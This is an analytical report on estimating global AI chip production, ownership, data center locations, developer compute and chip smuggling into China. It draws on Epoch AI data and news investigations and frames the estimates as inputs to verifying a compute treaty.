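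Seven million stacks would be enough for about 875,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, assuming eight stacks per chip. So the memory data included a sign of a large buildup before most of the chips existed. But without the reports about China, it would have been hard to tell stockpiling from other possible causes of the rise.

Packaging data was less useful for estimating chip output in early 2025. The model estimates that the four designers used 99 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter, and in many simulations they used more than 100 percent, which is impossible. For the full year, estimated use was above 100 percent of capacity in almost no simulations for packaging and in about 5 percent of them for HBM.

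Logic production is becoming a better indicator of AI chip output as AI uses a larger share of the newest production lines. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect AI to use just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Their definition of AI use is broader than Epoch AI's because it includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. Their figures cover only the 3-nanometer node, to which Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving their designs.

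TSMC's packaging records are becoming less complete. Nvidia has hired Amkor to package H200s for China, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's packaging technology to some extent. A count based only on TSMC's packaging lines would miss these chips, so inspectors would also need records from the other plants.

Converting a wafer count into a chip count also requires knowing the chip's design. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000, could instead make 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. How much computing power each chip provides matters just as much. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster.

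### Lags and stockpiles

Epoch AI puts the lag between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the chip at 10 weeks, within a plausible range of 8 to 14 weeks. Packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale, and the memory has to be ready by then.

The model shifts its figures to allow for the lag between production and sale. If Nvidia sells 100,000 chips between April and June, the model assigns the logic wafers for about 77,000 of them to the previous quarter and the wafers for the other 23,000 to the current one. It assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory to the previous quarter. An error in the lag matters most when production is growing quickly, because the model then compares each quarter's chips with too much or too little supply.

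Epoch AI has used different lags. Its methodology gives 10 weeks for logic, and its FAQ gives 12. A separate Epoch AI analysis uses 16 weeks and finds that the four designers took about 12 percent of advanced logic and more than 90 percent of both CoWoS and HBM. These versions also differ in other ways, but they all show the same broad picture.

Packaging records could alert inspectors to new chips about two months before the chips reach a buyer. Public estimates are much slower. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still listed its data as ending in the last quarter of 2025.

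Stockpiles make the gap between production and sale longer and harder to predict. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers once exports were allowed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia finished nearly half of them between July and September, and some as early as the first quarter. An analyst counting production would have included these chips, which sales figures would have left out, but might have assumed that they were already in use in a data center.

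An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile of unsold chips amounted to roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Huawei's entire 2025 output, which Epoch AI estimates at about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's accounts give only a rough idea of such stocks. In January 2026 the company held $8.8 billion of finished goods and another $8.8 billion of unfinished ones, across all its products. Epoch AI values the H200s at $3,480 each, or about $2.4 billion in total, which is more than a quarter of the finished goods. It has to guess what share of the unfinished goods had reached packaging, a figure that Nvidia and its packaging plants would know. The current model uses 70 percent, while the separate analysis with the 16-week lag used half.

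### Chinese production

Neither Huawei nor SMIC, which manufactures dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, reports how many it makes. Without Ascend revenue figures to work from, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, and it warns readers in its data table not to take the intervals for Huawei's chip counts too literally.

Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips. Epoch AI collected most of these estimates, and TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports one from Mizuho Securities. The range for 2026 is wider, from about 300,000 in a summary of SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) to the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects. Notebookcheck reports a figure in between.

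| Estimate from | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – | Possibly only chips made entirely in China |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | About 600,000 (planned) | Ascend 910C only |
| Mizuho Securities | 700,000 | – | Ascend 910A, 910B and 910C |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | – | Half 910B and half 910C |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | About 300,000 | The 2026 figure assumes no new smuggling and no surge in Chinese HBM |
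| Notebookcheck | – | About 1 million | Ascend 910C only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | All models, including chips with smuggled memory or without HBM |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 (200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs) amounts to 1.4 million dies. Bloomberg's figure leaves out the 910B. The Commerce Department's low number may exclude chips with foreign parts. That would leave out a great many, since Huawei relied heavily on dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

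Analysts at first underestimated how many of Huawei's dies came from TSMC. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought Huawei had obtained few dies from TSMC compared with SMIC's output. The following year, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. At about 77 dies per wafer, making that many would take at least 38,000 wafers.

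The stockpile of TSMC dies makes it very hard to work out SMIC's own production from the number of finished Ascends. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports SemiAnalysis's estimates of 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Together these chips contain about 2 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC if none were lost in packaging.

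SMIC's capacity doesn't show how many Ascend chips it makes either. SemiAnalysis expected the company to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, and Mizuho put the yield of the 910C at around 30 percent. If SMIC had that capacity all year, used a tenth of it for Ascends, and 30 percent of the dies worked, it could produce enough working dies for about 690,000 910Cs. Doubling the share of wafers would double the result. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows the real share, and SMIC also makes phone processors.

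For 2026, the main disagreement is over memory. Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower and more common type of memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with stockpiled HBM from Samsung and HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, with HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC
- 80,000 more 950DTs, with smuggled HBM

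Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is fairly close to SemiAnalysis's 300,000 for the whole year. Epoch AI's total is higher than SemiAnalysis's mainly because it expects Huawei to have other memory to use. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which supports the higher total.

Counting AI chips by their HBM would miss Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory instead. If Epoch AI is right, such a count would leave out half of Huawei's chips in 2026. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's input, because slower memory matters less there. Inspectors would also need to track this slower memory, although much of it goes into ordinary electronics.

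Errors in the Chinese figures have little effect on the world total. Epoch AI counts Huawei's 1.5 million chips as 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's expected 2026 output as 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's chips provide no more than 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. But a few hundred thousand chips could matter a great deal to a treaty that limits individual training runs.

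Estimates are better when a Chinese company publishes its numbers. Cambricon, a smaller designer that also uses SMIC, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. According to its annual report for 2025, it produced 127,673 chips and sold 117,436. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other devices, which leaves roughly 110,000 sales of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. The report's growth rates imply that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024, in line with independent estimates of its AI chip shipments.

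## Tracing chips to owners, sites and users

Production records stop at the finished package, so tracing AI chips further requires other evidence. Epoch AI publishes four datasets that attempt this, covering chip sales, the companies that own the chips, the data centers that house them and the AI developers that use them.

The datasets measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from each chip's top speed for 8-bit arithmetic. These figures are easy to mistake for chip counts. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 520,000 chips, equal to 852,000 H100-equivalents.

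Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 8, 2026. The total for all chips sold by the end of 2025 is now about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how much of that total outsiders can account for at each later step.

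| Step | H100-equivalents | Share known | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20.2 million | Starting point | Chip designers' revenue, prices and statements |
| Attributed to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% of sales | Nvidia's comments on its customers, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
| Operating at the end of 2025 | 16 million, or 12 million if installation is slower | About 60% to 80% of sales | Typical installation times |
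| In a cataloged data center | – | 46% of operating capacity in December 2026 (range 30% to 79%) | News, satellite images, permits |
| Attributed to one of five leading developers | About 6.1 million | About 38% of the 16 million operating | Power figures, cloud spending, rental deals |
| Used for final training runs | Unknown | 10% to 23% of research and development spending on computing, at three companies | Company filings, estimates for published models |

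These shares refer to different totals and dates, so multiplying them together would give a meaningless answer.

### Owners

Most AI computing power belongs to five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data center fleets: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their combined holdings at about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, or 71 percent of the world total, with Google alone holding about 5 million, or a quarter of the world total. CoreWeave's 0.85 million and xAI's 0.55 million bring the total for named companies to roughly 15.7 million. Chinese companies as a group have 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to owners grouped in the dataset as "Other".

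These numbers are estimates, not the result of tracking individual chips. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI divides up the company's revenue. Nvidia regularly says that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one spends. For example, they estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, which is about 21 percent of its data center revenue.

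Epoch AI then checked these shares against the hyperscalers' capital spending. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the estimate to about 13 percent.

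There is also a correction for bulk discounts, because a hyperscaler gets more chips for its money than a smaller customer:

extra chips per dollar = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. If they have half the market and a 10 percent discount, the formula gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6 percent.

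Access to Nvidia's own books would help, but less than one might expect, because Nvidia itself partly estimates where its chips go. It often sells to server makers, and according to its annual report, it estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. About a fifth of its revenue comes from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of the data center portion of this revenue was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

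Google's and Amazon's own chips have been much easier to trace to an owner, but this is changing. Google kept all of its TPUs until the end of 2025. Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion of TPU v7 chips to own directly, and Epoch AI expects Anthropic to receive 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. A foundry's record of a TPU wafer will therefore be weaker evidence of who owns the chips.

The uncertainty varies a lot between owners. For Google's TPUs, the 90 percent interval runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for AMD's chips depends largely on one research firm's figures for 2024. For most of AMD's 2025 AI chips, Epoch AI puts Meta's share at 30 to 60 percent.

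Mistakes made elsewhere also end up in "Other". In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from this category. The error had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the whole Chinese category, to both "Other" and the world total. The owners in "Other" include dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, national laboratories, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and Tesla, which has about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

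The Chinese figure covers only official purchases. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents with both included, well over twice the official figure. A second estimate in the same piece, based on the work that Chinese AI companies need to do, is 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guessing.

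Nor does the ownership dataset show which country the chips are in. American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad.

### From sale to operation

A chip may not be used until months after it is sold. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker, so assembly, shipping and installation can come after the sale.

There is little direct evidence of how long chips take to start operating after they are sold. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a typical lag of one quarter, within a range of half a quarter to two quarters. The sale comes 10 weeks after the wafer is finished, so on that assumption a die typically starts work more than five months after its wafer leaves the fab.

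The lag matters because sales are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the capacity operating at the end of 2025 from earlier sales. A one-quarter lag gives about 16 million H100-equivalents, which is everything sold by the end of September, while a two-quarter lag gives about 12 million.

A single average lag can also mislead. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running immediately. The world's stock roughly tripled during 2025, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would put only 6.7 million in operation at the end of the year. In Epoch AI's case, the true number would be a third of 20 million plus two-thirds of 6.7 million, or about 11 million.

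Some delays affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025, many of the new Nvidia GB200 servers that cloud companies had received sat idle for months because their racks overheated. Production and sales figures for that period would have overstated the computing power available for training.

### Sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covered about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46 percent of operating capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The newer figure excludes chips that are not yet running, so the two are not exactly comparable, but coverage has clearly grown a lot.

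The catalog now has 96 data centers, according to Epoch AI, and their computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. (SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which SpaceX acquired.) The five largest sites together have about 4.4 million.

Researchers usually start with a lead from a company announcement, news story, social media post or another database, then look for the building in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the area for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Sometimes they find a site by accident. While studying a Meta data center in Ohio, they noticed others nearby that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

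Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling units with large fans, around the building or on its roof
- rows of backup generators
- an electrical substation nearby

Local permits can add the owner's name, the number of buildings planned and the capacity of the generators, which need air quality permits because they burn diesel.

Because the chips themselves aren't visible, Epoch AI counts the fans on a site's cooling equipment, estimates how much heat the equipment can remove, and works back to the power the computers can draw. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Epoch AI expects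 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The next step is to divide the power by what each chip needs:

number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power per installed chip

A data center may look the same from above whether it holds H100s or B200s. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 of them. The same power can run only about 48,000 of the B200s in Nvidia's GB200 servers, but these provide as much computing power as about 121,000 H100s.

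When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about a quarter before the site opened. It gets that information from its ownership dataset, which depends on its sales estimates. For xAI, it does the reverse and estimates chip ownership from data about data centers. Agreement between these datasets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

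Small sites are the main gap. Epoch AI looks for the largest data centers first, and small ones get less news coverage and have fewer visible features. It warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't publish permits online.

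A "small" site can still be big enough to train a very large model. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, which need only about 23 megawatts. A catalog that leaves out sites of that size could be very useful for studying the industry but still miss many places where a treaty would require inspections.

Estimates of where the world's AI computing power is located also depend on which sites researchers have found. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of known clusters, placed about 75 percent of its dataset's total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI's ownership data attributes just over 5 percent to Chinese companies. Both figures for China could be right, because the first is based on where known clusters are located and the second on purchases.

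### Users

Knowing who owns a cluster often doesn't reveal who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI has mostly rented chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle buys the chips, two other companies own or partly own the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power.

Google and Meta own most of the chips their AI labs use, but both companies also use AI chips in large systems that choose advertisements and recommend content. Google also rents many of its chips to outside customers.

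On September 9, 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published estimates of the computing power available to five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
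| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate of OpenAI's chips has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converts this into H100-equivalents using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling when OpenAI added the power. Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatts covered computing equipment alone but allows a 10 percent chance that it included cooling and other uses, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate.

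The main source on Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo that its rival OpenAI sent to investors. OpenAI estimated the capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year, or its chips may have been cheaper to rent. Epoch AI allows for a wide range of values because OpenAI's estimate may be biased.

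An AI developer may use much less computing capacity than its parent company owns. To estimate Google DeepMind's share, Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 69 percent were operating, which leaves about 3.4 million. Google has said that around half of its machine learning capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall, which is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Google's statement supports the even split, but the 35 and 57 percent figures are largely guesswork.

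The estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the company's operating capacity, based partly on offhand remarks analysts made on a podcast. Epoch AI (2026) acknowledges that some of the dataset's uncertainty ranges also involve guesswork.

In May 2026, before the users dataset came out, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. The September medians for the three add up to about 3.5 million. That is 22 percent of 16 million, or about 30 percent if only 12 million were operating. All five developers together probably had less than half of the world's capacity. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising systems, scientific work and other uses, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much went to each.

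It is also unclear what counts as a developer's use of a chip. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its cloud customers, and counting those servers could raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25 percent. But OpenAI may not control them and may be unable to switch them to training. The estimates also include chips that are available to a developer but idle.

A data center's users can change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The chips, buildings and owner stayed the same, so a satellite image wouldn't have revealed the new user. This deal became public, but Epoch AI says the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use rented chips unless it requires cloud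 companies to check who their customers are.

### Final training runs

A developer's total capacity is still weak evidence about any one training run. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The lab could also use the chips for inference, such as answering customers' questions. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and R&D.

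Only a small part of research and development spending on computing goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu compared three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (March 23, 2026). Final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The companies spent the rest on running experiments, generating training data and training models they never released.

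For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from the listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used to train each published model:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 25 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the H800, an Nvidia chip made for China, would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Under the paper's ranges for ordinary training, 15 to 35 percent utilization and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the cost could be from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

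One model can change the result considerably. MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated spending on final runs, but it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, although the comparison still includes any money MiniMax spent on research for them.

All three shares are below 30 percent, but they are weak evidence about leading labs in general. OpenAI is the only one of the three at the frontier, and its figure is for 2024. The shares also measure spending instead of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

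OpenAI's figures still give a sense of scale. If half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents went to research and development, and a tenth of that half to final training runs, those runs would use about 5 percent of the total. That is about 87,000 H100-equivalents running all year, or less than half a percent of the 20.2 million sold worldwide. But OpenAI could do the same work in a month with about a million, and annual spending figures would not show which it had done.

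A treaty inspector couldn't ignore the other 90 percent of research spending either, because Denain and Wu count only training runs for publicly released models as final runs. A company might train a model above a treaty's threshold and keep it for internal use, and its accounts could list the cost under research.

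## Cases in which chips reached users their makers did not know

Estimates of who owns and uses AI chips rely heavily on what companies know about their customers. In several cases, the chips apparently ended up with someone other than the customer on record. TSMC made millions of dies for a Chinese designer, and they turned up in Huawei's processors. Nvidia chips sold to companies in Southeast Asia allegedly went on to China.

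### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

Huawei is on a US trade list that restricts it from receiving goods made with American technology. TSMC's fabs use American equipment, so the restriction covers the chips they make, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. But in the fall of 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. The die matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*.

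TSMC knew what it had made, how many dies it had shipped and who had paid for them, but it apparently didn't know that Huawei was getting them. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that the customer, Sophgo, was not on the trade list at the time and denied ever having had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

A single processor can't show how many others exist, but once investigators know its design, the foundry's order records can give them the total. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies of this design, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2.9 million. US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. These figures are compatible,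 but they leave room for a difference of almost a million dies, which TSMC could resolve from its own records.

Heim argued that TSMC should have refused the order, because the design was clearly for AI and the customer was headquartered in China. TSMC, however, says in its annual report for 2025 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about a chip's final use, and that foundries may be unable to verify the performance figures that export controls depend on.

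The size of the die supports Heim on the first point. About 77 of these dies fit on a wafer, so by the usual approximation each has an area of roughly 665 square millimeters. That is more than four-fifths the size of a B200 die and far larger than a phone processor. TSMC could therefore have worked out that it was making millions of large processors for a Chinese company, but it could not have learned from the wafers that the company would pass them to Huawei.

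TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, and in October 2024 it told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI-capable chips made at 7 nanometers or below. In January 2025 the United States added Sophgo to the trade list, which already included Huawei, and issued its new foundry rule.

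In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so one that large would imply at least $500 million worth of dies. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC mentions no penalty and says it is still answering the authorities' requests for information.

By the time TSMC stopped shipping, Huawei had a large stockpile. TechInsights (2025) completed its first analyses of the newer Ascend 910C the following August, and Notebookcheck reports that a teardown found TSMC dies in that chip too.

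### Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia

After Nvidia sells its chips, they can end up with users it does not know about. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each sale on the way to the user is an opportunity for smuggling.

The best-documented dispute concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia servers and rents them out. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) collects the main figures. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them.

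Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but didn't say how many were there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed denies smuggling and says that inspections by US and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nobody has publicly proved that any of the 50,000 chips reached China.

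Even if all the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, the case shows how quickly a designer can lose track of its products. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays two findings by Bloomberg. When Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. It is unclear whether these are the same 50,000 that the audit couldn't find. Although Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, Malaysian trade records show the company importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November. Customs records were apparently a better guide to Megaspeed's purchases than Nvidia's own count.

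In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. Their account of how it started does not mention production data. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person.

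Megaspeed also rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that this is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. An inspector could confirm the location and owner of every chip and still not know that a Chinese company was using them.

US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers with about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok. According to the indictment, the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many servers.

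Electricity demand provides an independent check on that claim. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the other half needed as much power as H100s, the whole set would need about 140 megawatts. Grunewald points out that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity in total. An official who knew the size of the order could have seen the problem without tracking any chips, but the foundry and the packaging plant had no record of that order.

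The charges remain unproven, and they do not specify where all $2.5 billion worth of servers went. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI lists a dozen alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 282,000 H100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for roughly nine-tenths of that computing power. Feldgoise treats the known schemes as a minimum for the total. Epoch AI is more cautious because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, but it is still almost certain that the true total is higher.

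To estimate the total, it uses two methods. One starts with the alleged diversions, reduces them to allow for false or exaggerated reports, and divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have probably detected:

total smuggled = diversions that reached China ÷ share detected

If 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions reached China, and these were a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they were a tenth, and under 190,000 if they were four-fifths. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Its central value of 25 percent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

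The other method starts with sellers inside China. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. The Financial Times later reported $1 billion of sales in about three months of 2025. Nvidia told the newspaper it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

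Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells, then adding an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. For example, 75 sellers each selling 1,600 chips a year would sell 120,000. If they handled 82 percent of smuggled chips, the annual total would be about 146,000. Sales per seller are very uncertain, with a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for most of the period. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

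Averaging the two sets of simulated results, with more weight on the diversion cases, produces the published estimate of 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The real uncertainty is probably wider. The interval's lower end is higher than in either method alone, which would make sense if the two methods had unrelated errors, but both rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and five cases appear in both lists.

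Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. This agrees with the 466,000 chips given by Epoch AI's model, and the two figures may come from the same model. Epoch AI's larger figure of 660,000 is not a count of chips. Both estimates cover the same period, because Epoch AI's total "through 2025" consists of estimates for 2024 and 2025. CSET has not made a competing estimate, and its *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) says that the exact volume is unknown.

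Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A ChinaTalk analyst extended that work to 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the medians, and the yearly medians don't add up exactly to the totals.

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
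|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

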